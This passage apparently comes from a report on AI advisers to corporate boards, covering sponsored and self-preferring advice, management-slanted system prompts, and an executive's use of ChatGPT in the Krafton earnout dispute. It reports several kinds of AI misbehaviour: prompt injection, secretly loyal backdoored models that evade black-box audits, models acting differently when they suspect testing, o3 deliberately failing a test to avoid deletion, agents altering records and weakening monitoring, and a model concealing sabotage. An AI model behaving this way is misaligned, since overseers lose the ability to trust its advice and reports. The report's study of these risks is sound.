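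## Can someone slant the advice without the board knowing?

Models can steer every company toward the same fashionable answer without anyone intending it. But many people have an interest in what a board hears. A software vendor wants its contract renewed, a seller wants a high price, and a chief executive may want a deal approved. They could tilt an AI adviser's answers at several points:

| Where the slant can enter | Who could put it there | Evidence so far |
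|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, or someone who tampers with the training data | Experiments |
| Hidden instructions | The vendor, or whoever sets up the tool | One public case of tampering, plus experiments with sponsors |
| Choice and ranking of sources | The vendor, or sellers who want to rank higher | Experiments with shopping assistants |
| Paid placement | Advertisers | Labeled ads in real use, covert promotion in experiments |
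| What the tool may read | Management | Only proposed, though a related experiment exists |
| Text planted in documents | The other side in a deal | Real cases in academic papers, only proposed for acquisitions |
| The model itself | Nobody | Experiments and a few real incidents |

### Sponsors and hidden instructions

A chatbot follows a system prompt, a set of instructions written by the vendor or the company that runs the tool, which the user normally can't see. Most system prompts are harmless, but in May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI said that someone had changed its instructions without authorization. People noticed because the subject was out of place. A preference for one software supplier would fit much more naturally into business advice, so a board might not notice it.

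In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) set up 23 models as a travel site's booking assistant, with a system prompt that encouraged them to favor sponsoring airlines but did not require it. Each model could recommend a sponsored flight costing $1,200 to $1,500 or another costing $500 to $700. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with ten freely downloadable models and two older OpenAI models. The ten recommended the sponsored flight 47 percent of the time on average, ranging from 17 to 81 percent. When the user asked to book the cheaper flight, the ten still brought up the sponsored one in 42 percent of cases, usually without making clear that it was sponsored. In another test, the system prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, and the user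 described being in financial distress. Both OpenAI models promoted the lenders every time.

The exact percentages are unreliable. GPT-4o chose the sponsored flight in 45 percent of the new trials, compared with about 71 percent in the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the model between the two studies. Maier and colleagues also made three technical mistakes when they first copied the method from its written description, and each shifted a result by tens of percentage points.

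Nearly all of the slant disappeared when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. The share of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 percent to 1.0 percent across the ten models, and to zero for the OpenAI models. A board could easily make the same request, but the models in this test were given both flights and both prices. If a board's tool never finds the cheaper supplier, the comparison table will leave it out too.

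Covert promotion also influences people. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book with the help of either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose these books nearly three times as often when the chatbot promoted them as when the search engine displayed them in the usual way for sponsored results.

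It is less clear that this hurt anyone. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports no significant drop in how much participants valued their book, as measured by letting them swap it for a dollar. But a company could lose much more on a disappointing ten-year software contract than a participant could on an e-book.

That paper examines a subtler method, in which an assistant steers people through the questions it asks. The paper's test used only simulated shoppers. An assistant helping Harrow Pumps choose accounting software could favor a sponsor without saying anything false, by asking whether the company needs a Vietnamese version, which only the sponsor sells, and never asking about the budget.

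How a tool ranks sources can have a similar effect. The paper cites experiments by Allouah and colleagues in which shopping assistants responded differently to sponsored labels than to platform endorsements. A business tool that searches the web also has to weigh such signals, and a director sees only the sources it selects.

### Advertising and customers' data

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and later announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to OpenAI (2026), the ads are for adults on its Free and Go plans, and the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans have none. The company promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and conversations stay private. According to BestMediaInfo, it also labels ads as sponsored and separates them visually from the answer.

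Quartz contrasts this with Anthropic, which chose not to carry ads. It also reports that Google is testing ads in its AI search results and has signaled that Gemini will eventually carry them, and that Microsoft's Copilot has had sponsored content from the beginning.

When a director asks a free chatbot how to finance a takeover and sees a labeled ad for a bank below the answer, the ad isn't a hidden slant, because the director can tell that the bank paid for it. But the director can't easily check whether the answer itself is independent, and has to take the vendor's word for it.

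BestMediaInfo reports that OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and earlier responses to ads. A director's questions about a confidential deal could therefore affect which ads appear, even if no advertiser ever reads the questions. Whether the vendor may also train its models on uploaded board papers depends on the plan, the settings and the contract.

### Asking a model about its own maker

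Suppose Harrow's board tool runs on a vendor's model, and the vendor's contract is up for renewal. The board asks the tool to compare the vendor's offer with a rival's. The model may favor the vendor even if no one instructed it to.

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found this tendency in eight models. In one experiment, they posed as a software executive and asked models to rate a security product that ran on one AI model rather than a competing one. They also changed the name that the system prompt gave the model doing the rating. These are GPT-4o's average ratings on a seven-point scale:

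| Name in the system prompt | Product runs on GPT | Product runs on Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.74 | 5.62 |
| Gemini | 5.60 | 5.88 |

Changing the model's assigned name reversed the ranking. Across all the business and medical scenarios, the answers favored the option linked to that name 65.6 percent of the time. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased lowered the figure only to 64.9 percent.

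These preferences followed the name a model was given, even when that name was false or belonged to a model that didn't exist. This makes it less likely that developers deliberately trained their models to promote their own products. Leaving the name out of a model's instructions may partly remedy the problem, since GPT-4o showed no significant preference in a word-association test when its instructions didn't name it. But these were 2025 models, and newer ones may identify themselves without being given a name.

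The gaps in the ratings were small, often less than a quarter of a point. If one offer is clearly better, this bias probably won't change the result. It could matter when two offers are close, which is also when a board is most likely to ask for help.

### What management lets the tool read

Whoever sets up the board's tool writes its instructions, and at most companies that will be someone who works for management. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight leading models evaluated an investment. The information about the investment stayed the same, but the experiment changed two sentences in the system prompt that specified whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor.

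This was enough to bias the recommendations toward the supervisor's interests, even at the company's expense, and the models often presented the biased recommendations as objective business advice. The researchers conclude that the models were serving the chief executive's personal incentives rather than responding to the company's circumstances, such as how close it was to an earnings target.

For boards, this may be the most important experiment on slanted advice, because it shows how easily advice can be slanted, even unintentionally. A company secretary who reports to the chief executive might write "you assist the chief executive's office" just because it is true. A board can easily read the instructions and ask who wrote them.

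Management can also choose which files the board's tool can search, and the tool can't find a contract that nobody loaded. Management has always had this power over board papers, but directors know when they have read only those papers. When a tool answers any question they ask, they may assume it has searched all the company's records.

A board's AI tool may fail to challenge management's AI-written papers because it may give too much weight to several that agree. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models most strongly favored a consensus of other AI systems, although they did not discount a human consensus. If Harrow's deal team, lawyers and consultants all used AI and missed the same contract term, the board's tool could treat their agreement as confirmation.

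The other side in a deal also controls some of what the tool reads. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it examines as text, so it may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. This is called prompt injection. Maier and colleagues note that OWASP, a leading software security project, ranks it among the ten main risks of language models. In 2025, some academics hid instructions in their papers for AI reviewers to praise the work.

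In acquisitions, planted text is still only a hypothetical risk. A seller has a motive to plant it, because the buyer's software will read thousands of pages that no person will open. But the text would stay in the files as evidence of fraud, which should deter most sellers. They can get much the same result more safely by burying bad news in long documents.

### Hidden objectives and secret loyalties

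A developer, or someone with access to the developer's training process, could build the slant into the model itself. In 2025, Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors would find such a hidden objective. Some teams trained models to have one, and others tried to discover it with different levels of access. According to the summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), tools that analyze a model's internal activity could recover hidden objectives, but simply asking the model never worked under realistic conditions.

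Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe a kind of hidden objective they call a secret loyalty. A model with a secret loyalty covertly advances the interests of a specific person or group while otherwise appearing to work normally. They worry that leaders of powerful institutions could use such models to seize power. In a business, such a model could, for example, favor one bank whenever the company discussed a large loan.

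Lamerton and Roger trained a narrow loyalty of this kind into three small versions of Qwen, a freely downloadable model. The models were trained to encourage users with extreme views to take harmful actions that would benefit one politician, and they did so in about 70 percent of the conversations that met the conditions. The rate was at most 2.5 percent when the user didn't hold such views and at most 1 percent when the conversation was about a different politician. In ordinary conversations, the models behaved almost exactly as they had before the training.

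The researchers then tested black-box audits, in which the auditor can only give the model text and read the results. Auditors using five standard techniques found nothing if they didn't already know which politician the model favored, even when they knew what kind of conversation would trigger the loyalty. When they knew the politician, the best technique succeeded in 17 percent of attempts.

Searching the training data worked better. Another AI model could pick out the harmful examples even when they made up a small share of the data, though less precisely as that share fell. But a board that rents access to a model usually can't inspect its training data, so it has to rely on the developer or an outside auditor to do it.

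These models were small, and their loyalty was extreme. A mild preference for one bank could be even harder to detect, since each recommendation might be reasonable and only the pattern across them would reveal the bias. But boards should probably worry about the system prompt first, because anyone who sets up a tool can change two sentences in its prompt, while training a secret loyalty takes access and skill.

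### When the model is the source

A slant can also come from the model without anyone intending it. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found that AI agents analyzing the same data reached different conclusions, which strongly matched their earlier views. Those views did not appear in the task or the record of the decision. A board that received such an analysis of Binh's market would see the data, the method and the conclusion, but not the model's starting opinion. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was much more consistent than the others.

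Some models have also behaved as if they were protecting themselves. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the think tank IAPS, describes a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry exam that included a note saying high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted wrong ones. The setup was artificial, but incidents have also occurred in real use. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own work and weaken the monitoring of the company's internal systems, although this was visible in their written reasoning.

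This means a board shouldn't assume a model is neutral just because nobody told it to take a side, but it doesn't show that a model would slant its advice in order to stay in use.

### Why tests may miss a slant

Testing a model for slanted advice works only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, the institute found that in 96 percent of test runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

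A model that considers this possibility does not necessarily conclude that it is in a test, or change its behavior. But if it does, the effect on the results can be large. Suppose a model gives slanted advice 2 percent of the time when it suspects a test, and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, the testers will measure this rate:

0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 10% = 2.3%

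In real use, the rate would be close to 10 percent, because the system rarely treats its situation as a test. Running more tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident in the wrong rate without correcting it.

There is some evidence that this happens. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it. The researcher did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

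Anthropic has looked for the same problem in its own safety tests by examining the model's internal activity. In 43 percent of the test conversations it audited, awareness of being tested appeared to shape something the model chose to do, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behavior. Without that information, readers can't tell how much to adjust the results.

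Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming a weaker check. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, could solve math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do that much unwritten work could compare two suppliers without leaving much for an auditor to read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's technical report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some of these changes are happening faster than expected.

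AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when bad behavior requires long reasoning or is hard to hide. A vendor's good test results therefore give a board some evidence that a tool is neutral, but weaker evidence than they would have given for older models.

### Releasing a model on its own advice

The conflict is greatest when an AI company's board decides whether to release the company's own model. Suppose Ostrey, a fictional AI company, has a new model ready. The company's revenue plan assumes a release this quarter, and a rival is about to launch. Staff used the new model to write some of the safety tests, read thousands of test conversations and draft the board paper, which rates the risk as low.

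Everyone on the board can see management's interest, but they can't as easily see how many of the judgments behind "low" came from the model. If the model tends to rate products with its own name more highly, it may have graded borderline answers too kindly. If it behaved better because it detected the tests, any reader, human or AI, would find nothing wrong in the conversations. One worrying example could also get lost in a summary of thousands of conversations, as easily as Binh's customer contract did.

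Researchers have started to test how far a lab can trust a model with this kind of work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI lab to see whether they would sabotage safety research. In separate tests, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos Preview a work history that already included reasoning about sabotage. In 65 percent of the cases where it continued the sabotage, the model presented its work as harmless despite that reasoning, compared with 5 to 8 percent for two other Claude models. Because the sabotage was already under way in the history, the figure does not measure how often the model would start it unprompted.

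Ostrey's directors could ask for a list of the steps the new model carried out, and have people or a different company's model repeat the important ones. They could also ask what result would have stopped the release, and whether anyone wrote that down before the tests began. If nobody can name such a result, the safety paper probably had little influence on the decision.

Developers sometimes report bad news about their own products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published with the release in September, raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. This suggests candor, although the company that made the assessment also decided to release the model.

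An outside reviewer can help, depending on the terms of the review. Before Mythos 5.2's release, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, examined how well the model could do AI research. At the top of its summary, METR discloses that the agreement was unpaid, that Anthropic could review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final version. It also says its conclusions rest partly on information from Anthropic. These disclosures don't make the review fully independent, but a director who reads them knows what to ask about.

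### Bankers and consultants have conflicts too

Boards have always taken advice from people with something to gain. An investment bank usually earns most of its fee only if the deal closes, and a consulting firm hopes for another project. The vendor of an AI tool sold on a flat subscription has no direct stake in whether Harrow buys Binh, so the tool could well be the board's least conflicted adviser.

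Bankers, however, have to disclose more. When public shareholders will see a US bank's opinion that a deal's price is fair, the brokerage industry's regulator, FINRA, requires the bank to disclose certain conflicts. These include a fee that depends on the deal closing and any material relationship with the companies involved during the previous two years. Courts can also make a bank pay for hiding a conflict. In 2015 Delaware's Supreme Court upheld a judgment of about $76 million against RBC Capital Markets, which had advised the ambulance company Rural/Metro on its sale while trying to win work financing the buyer.

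Consultants face fewer public rules, except in settings such as US bankruptcy cases. In 2019 McKinsey agreed to pay $15 million to settle claims that it had disclosed too little about its connections in such cases. Otherwise, companies mostly rely on contracts and the consulting firm's reputation.

AI vendors' disclosures are more like the consultants' than the bankers'. Ad labels and published test results give a board some information, but a vendor does not have to attach a statement of its interests when its chatbot recommends renewing its contract. It is also much less clear whether a vendor would have to pay damages for slanted advice.

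Slanted advice is also harder to police when it comes from an AI system than when it comes from a person. In a dispute over a banker's advice, lawyers can read the bank's emails and question the banker under oath. A slant that comes from training may leave no email, and the model's explanation is not reliable evidence of what produced the advice.

But a board can test an AI adviser in a way it can't test a banker. Harrow's company secretary could give the tool the same two offers a hundred times, swap the vendors' names in half the trials, and count how often the recommendation follows the name instead of the offer. Lehr and colleagues used a similar method to find the models' preference for themselves. The test would not catch a carefully hidden loyalty, but it could in an afternoon reveal a simple preference for the vendor.

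## How does AI change what chief executives tell their boards?

If a chief executive takes problems to an AI adviser that she would once have taken to her directors, the board could end up less informed, even if the AI's advice is unbiased. But some expect AI to narrow the gap between what management knows and what the board knows. Nobody seems to have measured what chief executives tell their boards before and after they start using AI, so the dispute rests mostly on theory.

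### The hopeful view

Optimists think directors mainly lack analysis. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen and Heide, 2026), a World Economic Forum article, points out that boards have relied on management not only to carry out the strategy but also to choose what information they see. AI could give directors their own scenario analysis, risk detection and outside perspectives. Board meetings could then spend less time on briefings and more on challenge and debate. The article adds that courts and investors may come to expect more of directors as a result.

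At Harrow Pumps, a director could load five years of board papers into an approved tool and find that management had overestimated first-year sales at four of the last five companies it bought. The director would then ask harder questions about the forecast for Binh Valve, without needing the finance department's help.

That would be a real gain, but the tool would still miss anything Binh's founder told Harrow's chief executive in private. The article is also mostly a forecast, and Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells software.

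Better AI tools may not lead boards to ask harder questions. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) reports that boards inclined to trust AI stayed receptive to flawed proposals, while skeptical boards rejected them much more reliably. Labeling a proposal as AI-generated made the skeptical boards more cautious but hardly affected the trusting ones. The trusting boards also favored proposals to hand decisions to AI, most strongly when those proposals were flawed. The boards were apparently simulated, so the study is only weak evidence about real directors.

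### Why asking for help is risky

In the August 2026 revision of *Artificial intelligence in the boardroom*, Daniel Ferreira and Jin Li assume that directors are already excellent analysts. These directors may still lack a chief executive who admits that she needs them.

In the model, the chief executive looks for deals and assesses each one. A deal's difficulty is *x* and her knowledge is *z*. Both are random numbers, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and nobody can observe either. She assesses the deal correctly if *x* is no greater than *z*, which happens half the time. She then checks her answer and learns whether it was right.

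If it was wrong, the chief executive can ask the board for help. The directors can solve any problem, but helping her takes time from their other duties. With probability *η*, the company loses as much from this as it gains from solving the problem. Ferreira and Li set *η* at 0.4 in their graphs, so the company gains from the board's help 60 percent of the time.

Asking also reveals something about her. A newly hired chief executive has an average *z* of 0.5, but one who has just failed on a problem has an average of only 0.33, so the company would probably do better with a replacement. Whether the board acts on this depends on its independence. The model calls this monitoring intensity, *π*, which is the probability that the board turns out to be willing to fire her. Let *w* be her bonus for a successful deal and *B* what keeping her job is worth to her. She asks for help if:

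(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ B

The left side is what she expects if she asks, a 60 percent chance of the bonus and some chance of keeping her job. The right side is what she gets if she stays quiet, no bonus but a safe job. If the board is too quick to fire people, she stays quiet. Owners may therefore prefer a board that is somewhat friendly to the chief executive, even though it will sometimes keep a weak one. This part of the argument predates chatbots, and Ferreira published a version of it with Renée Adams in 2007.

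### What a private AI adviser adds

AI can help the chief executive in two ways. As a tool, it multiplies her knowledge *z* by *α*, so she can solve any problem up to difficulty *αz*. As an independent problem solver, it solves a share *κ* of the problems that she can't.

Suppose that *α* = 1, so AI does not improve the chief executive's own work, and *κ* = 0.36. The AI can solve any problem up to difficulty 0.6 (the square root of 0.36), which is 60 percent of all problems. But it solves only 36 percent of the problems she cannot solve herself, because those tend to be hard. AI therefore reduces the share of problems she cannot solve without the board from 50 percent to 50% × (1 − 0.36) = 32 percent.

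If she stays quiet, she now has a 36 percent chance of earning the bonus anyway. The condition for asking the board becomes:

(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ κw + B

This can hold only if *π* is lower than before, so the owners have to choose a friendlier board. Looking for deals is risky for the chief executive because it may expose her limits. A friendlier board reduces that risk, so a smaller bonus is enough to keep her looking. But a smaller bonus also makes the board's help worth less to her, so the owners have to choose an even friendlier board.

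The table's figures come from the paper's formulas, using the values in its graphs (*η* = 0.4, *B* = 0.048, and a cost to her of 0.02 for finding a deal). One solved problem is worth 1.

| What AI can do | Monitoring (π) | Bonus for success | Chance she is fired after the first period | Company's expected profit over two periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 0.040 | 25% | 1.565 |
| Solves problems alone (α = 1, κ = 0.36) | 15% | 0.029 | 7% | 1.561 |
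| Improves her own work (α = 1.5, κ = 0) | 38% | 0.030 | 13% | 1.704 |
| Both (α = 1.5, κ = 0.36) | 13% | 0.025 | 4% | 1.697 |

AI that can replace the board's advice and AI that makes the chief executive better at her job both reduce monitoring, pay and turnover, but the first lowers the company's value and the second raises it. The chief executive is equally well off in every case, because her lower pay exactly offsets her greater job security.

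These values are illustrative rather than estimates for real companies. An AI that solves problems alone cuts monitoring by more than two thirds but lowers profit by only about 0.2 percent, while an AI that improves the chief executive's work raises profit by about 9 percent. An owner who fully accepts the model could therefore still want the chief executive to have AI.

It therefore matters which kind of AI executives have. Ferreira and Li cite a 2025 survey in which 76 percent of executives saw AI agents more as coworkers than as tools, but the survey did not measure how many problems AI solves for them. The paper also considers AI that helps to find deals. If the AI only makes the search easier, pay and monitoring fall as before. If it can find deals by itself, both rise at first, because owners have to pay the chief executive more to search herself. Both collapse once her search is no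 longer worth paying for.

### Does the board learn less?

In the main version of the model, the board still hears about 50 percent of problems. The share doesn't fall to 32 percent because the chief executive has time to check her own answer but not a second one, so she can't tell whether the AI has solved the problem. The board's help is more reliable than the AI's, at 60 percent compared with 36, so the owners want her to keep asking for it, and they make the board friendly enough that she does.

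The chief executive never uses the AI in place of the board, but her ability to do so still causes harm. It forces the owners to make it safer for her to ask the board, so the board learns as much as before but acts on what it learns less often.

The 32 percent figure does apply in a case covered in the paper's online appendix, where the chief executive has time to check the AI's answer too. She then tries the AI first and goes to the board only if it fails. Ferreira and Li call the result camouflage, because a weak chief executive whom the AI has helped looks the same to the board as a strong one. With *κ* = 0.36, about a quarter of the chief executives who didn't ask the board for help would be weak ones whom the AI had helped.

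Fast checking also has an advantage, because the chief executive has already tried the AI by the time she considers asking the board. The AI is then no longer an alternative to the directors' advice, so owners need not make the board as friendly. With *κ* = 0.2, the appendix's formulas give monitoring of 42 percent, compared with 28 percent when checking is slow and 50 percent without AI.

The recovery may be smaller than that, because the appendix seems to reverse one comparison. A problem the AI can't solve is usually hard, so a chief executive's failure to solve it is weaker evidence that she knows little. Chief executives who ask after the AI has failed would therefore know more, on average, than those who ask without having tried it, but the appendix says they know less. With *κ* = 0.36, their average knowledge would be 0.41, rather than below 0.33. That is still lower than a new hire's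 0.5, but the company gains less by replacing them, and owners have less reason to monitor.

### When the board has AI too

Optimists might reply that directors should be given AI too. In the model, this helps if it makes the board a better adviser, because the chief executive then gains more by asking for help. In the example with *κ* = 0.36, if AI raised the success rate of the board's help from 60 to 70 percent, monitoring would rise from 15 to 21 percent. In the same example, improvement past about 71 percent would backfire. A board that can rescue nearly every deal gains so little from replacing a weak chief executive that the owners would stop monitoring altogether.

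Ferreira and Li find that AI raises monitoring overall only if it helps directors considerably more than it helps the chief executive. If both gain equally, monitoring still falls, because the chief executive's bonus shrinks.

The model also allows for AI that uncovers problems the chief executive has not mentioned, which is close to what the optimists hope for. This makes no difference in the model, because the owners have already made the board friendly enough that the chief executive reports every problem she can't solve, leaving the board nothing to discover.

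This result depends on how the board treats a chief executive it catches hiding a problem. In the model, the board treats her exactly as if she had come forward, so a friendly board keeps her. Many real directors would be angrier about the concealment than about the problem. The paper's appendix makes a similar assumption about impostors, whom even a friendly board will fire once it discovers them.

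Suppose we change only that assumption, so that any board would fire a chief executive for concealment and AI gives the board a one in four chance of discovering it. With *κ* = 0.36, the same equations would then allow monitoring of about 39 percent instead of 15. The chief executive would risk more by staying silent, so the owners could have a stricter board. The hopeful view is more plausible if AI can uncover what management has left out and directors are willing to punish the omission.

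### When the chief executive wants the wrong deal

The chief executive in Ferreira and Li's model wants her deals to succeed. *When Corporate AI Adoption Backfires* (J. J. Chen and B. Y. Han, 2026) studies one who doesn't share the owners' goals. As Ferreira and Li summarize the paper, AI gives a biased chief executive more detailed and precise hard information, which leaves her more room to make biased decisions. Companies can limit the damage by changing her contract, but at a cost, and AI may reduce both profits and welfare.

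Suppose Harrow's chief executive mainly wants to run a bigger company. If she had detailed data on hundreds of past acquisitions, rather than only a rough average, she could pick out the deals that make Binh look good, and every figure she showed the board would be true.

The two theories call for different remedies. A friendlier board encourages an honest but insecure chief executive to speak up, though it would probably give a biased one even more freedom. Owners rarely know which kind of chief executive they have. The American Finance Association has put both papers in the same session of its 2027 meeting.

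### How realistic are the assumptions?

The model treats the board as one person, and the April draft of *Artificial intelligence in the boardroom* gave the board a single director. A real chief executive can call one director she trusts, such as the former factory manager on Harrow's board, without admitting her doubts to all the people who might fire her, so asking is safer than in the model. She also has to bring a large acquisition to the board, so the model better fits the earlier stage, when she has doubts about a deal and decides whether to share them.

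A friendlier board would not help a chief executive who doesn't realize she has failed. In the film quiz experiments, people who had AI almost stopped saying "I don't know", even though the AI's answers were usually wrong. A chief executive may stop asking for help because she believes the chatbot has solved the problem.

Owners may also be unable to choose a friendlier board. US stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, and shareholders usually vote on candidates picked by the existing board. If the board can't become friendlier, a struggling chief executive in the model will ask for help only some of the time, so the board would learn less, as in the simple version of the story.

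If severance pay could fully compensate a chief executive for losing her job, she would have no reason to hide a problem, and the board could be as strict as the owners liked. Ferreira and Li assume that severance is capped, noting that US tax penalties effectively limit it to three times base salary. They add that generous severance attracts impostors, and that AI makes expertise easier to fake.

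Finally, the model assumes that the company can neither see nor prevent her use of AI. *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (2025), which studies consulting firms, recommends requiring staff to disclose their use of ChatGPT and letting managers track it. Such policies are harder to enforce on a chief executive, who can use a personal phone and may supervise whoever reads the logs. Even with a complete log, the board would still need to know whether she could have solved the problem without AI, since strong chief executives use it too.

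The model also requires the board to be a better adviser than AI. As *κ* approaches the board's success rate, the best level of monitoring falls to zero, and beyond that point the chief executive has no reason to ask the board.

### What data would settle it?

The model predicts that when chief executives gain access to AI, boards become less independent, turnover falls and incentive pay shrinks. Comparing companies that use AI with those that don't would not test this, because AI may also make the whole company more productive. Ferreira and Li say researchers need changes in chief executives' AI use that are unrelated to other changes in productivity and governance. Such changes are rare. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, but boards don't change that quickly.

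Lower turnover among chief executives would not be enough evidence either, because AI might have made them better at their jobs. A more precise test is whether boards become less likely to replace those who perform badly. The appendix suggests another test: boards should be more independent where AI tools speed up checking than where the tools only produce answers.

The most direct evidence would come from board papers, minutes and directors' call records. Researchers could measure how often and how early chief executives raise problems they haven't yet solved, and how often directors learn of those problems from someone else. Directors should find more problems for themselves if AI narrows the information gap between them and chief executives. If chief executives are taking their doubts to a chatbot instead of the board, more proposals should reach the board with every question apparently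 settled.

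## What happened when executives' chatbot advice reached the courts?

An executive's conversations with a chatbot usually stay private, but an opponent in a lawsuit can demand to see them. In 2026, courts in Delaware and New South Wales each ruled against business leaders who had asked ChatGPT for help against colleagues they wanted to remove.

### Krafton's second payment

In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), Lori Will, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, ruled on a dispute over Krafton's 2021 purchase of Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game *Subnautica*. Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, paid $500 million upfront and promised an earnout of up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough. The studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its manager, Ted Gill, kept operational control, including over when to release games,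 for as long as any of them worked there. Krafton could fire them only for a few serious reasons, such as fraud or a felony.

The earnout depended on the studio's best four consecutive quarters before the end of 2025, a deadline the sellers could extend by six months:

earnout = 3.12 × (revenue − $69.8 million), up to $250 million

Krafton therefore owed $3.12 for each dollar above the threshold, but nothing for a sale delayed past the deadline. In May 2025, its finance team projected that releasing *Subnautica 2* that August would lead to a $191.8 million payment. In its own analysis, Krafton valued the studio at about $93.5 million.

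Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the purchase and felt the company had overpaid. He wrote that a director who let himself be a "pushover" would be breaching his duty. By the end of May, he had brought in the legal department and Maria Park, the head of corporate development, and was considering firing the three men. A Krafton employee who worked with the studio told a colleague he was starting to think people were looking for excuses not to pay.

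On 2 June, Park warned Kim that Krafton would probably still owe the earnout even if it fired the three for cause, and that firing them could bring "lawsuit and reputation risk". Kim then consulted ChatGPT and complained to Park that it had also started to answer that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He called the agreement "a contract under which we can only be dragged around". Fortune (2026) describes Kim as opening ChatGPT instead of calling his lawyers, but the legal department was already involved.

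### The "No-Deal" plan

At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim formed a task force called Project X, which was to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. He also asked the chatbot what to do if the negotiations failed. It produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which Kim shared with Richard Yoon, the head of strategy and operations. Will found that Krafton followed most of the recommendations over the next month:

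| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Tell the story first, stressing quality and the fans' trust | Posted a message on the studio's websites saying it had asked the founders to lead the game again and, falsely, that they were considering it |
| Secure "control points", including publishing rights and access to the code | Locked the studio out of its account on Steam, the largest store for its PC games |
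| Prepare a legal defense, log communications and seek outside advice | Sent the founders a letter of demands and collected evidence of Cleveland's film work |
| Offer key staff reasons to stay, and have replacements ready | Nothing comparable appears in the judge's account of that month, and key staff later quit |
| Combine hard and soft tactics so that moderates at the studio push for compromise | Discussed a buyout with Gill while the studio remained locked out |

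The judge herself matched the first three recommendations to Krafton's actions. The last match is weaker, because a company in a dispute like this would probably have negotiated anyway.

On 27 June, with the talks stalled, Yoon told Kim that it might be easier "to just do a takeover". Kim replied, "Set a date." Four days later, Krafton fired all three men, saying they intended to release the game too early. It replaced Gill with a part-time chief executive who had never played any of the studio's games.

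### The ruling and the settlement

By trial, Krafton had dropped the argument about an early release and instead said that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three men had downloaded large amounts of company data. Will rejected both reasons. The contract required an "intentional act of dishonesty", which she read as an act meant to deceive, and Krafton had known about the founders' smaller roles for more than a year. Its own finance team had processed the cut in their salaries from nearly $400,000 to $100,000. The two founders had downloaded about 172,000 files, but Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger explain in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* that the court saw this as a wrongful but good-faith attempt to protect the studio's work.

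The judge ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill, give him back control of the release and restore his access to Steam. She also barred Krafton from using the studio's board to get around the order. She extended the earnout deadline by the 258 days Gill had been out, to 15 September 2026. She did not reinstate the founders, because the contract let the studio keep control as long as one of the three remained. She left damages to a second phase.

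The second phase never took place. An early version of *Subnautica 2* came out in May and sold more than 4 million copies, enough to trigger the payout, according to Engadget's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (2026). The two sides then settled and agreed to drop all pending proceedings, so no court will rule on the damages and no appeal court is likely to review the decision. *Krafton Reaches Settlement Over Unknown Worlds Dispute, Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (Huh and Lee, 2026) reports that the dismissal was filed on 30 June and that Krafton did not disclose the terms. Gill, who left again as part of the settlement, said the development team would get "significantly more" than the original deal offered, which would mean that Krafton's attempt to avoid the payment increased it.

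### What did ChatGPT add?

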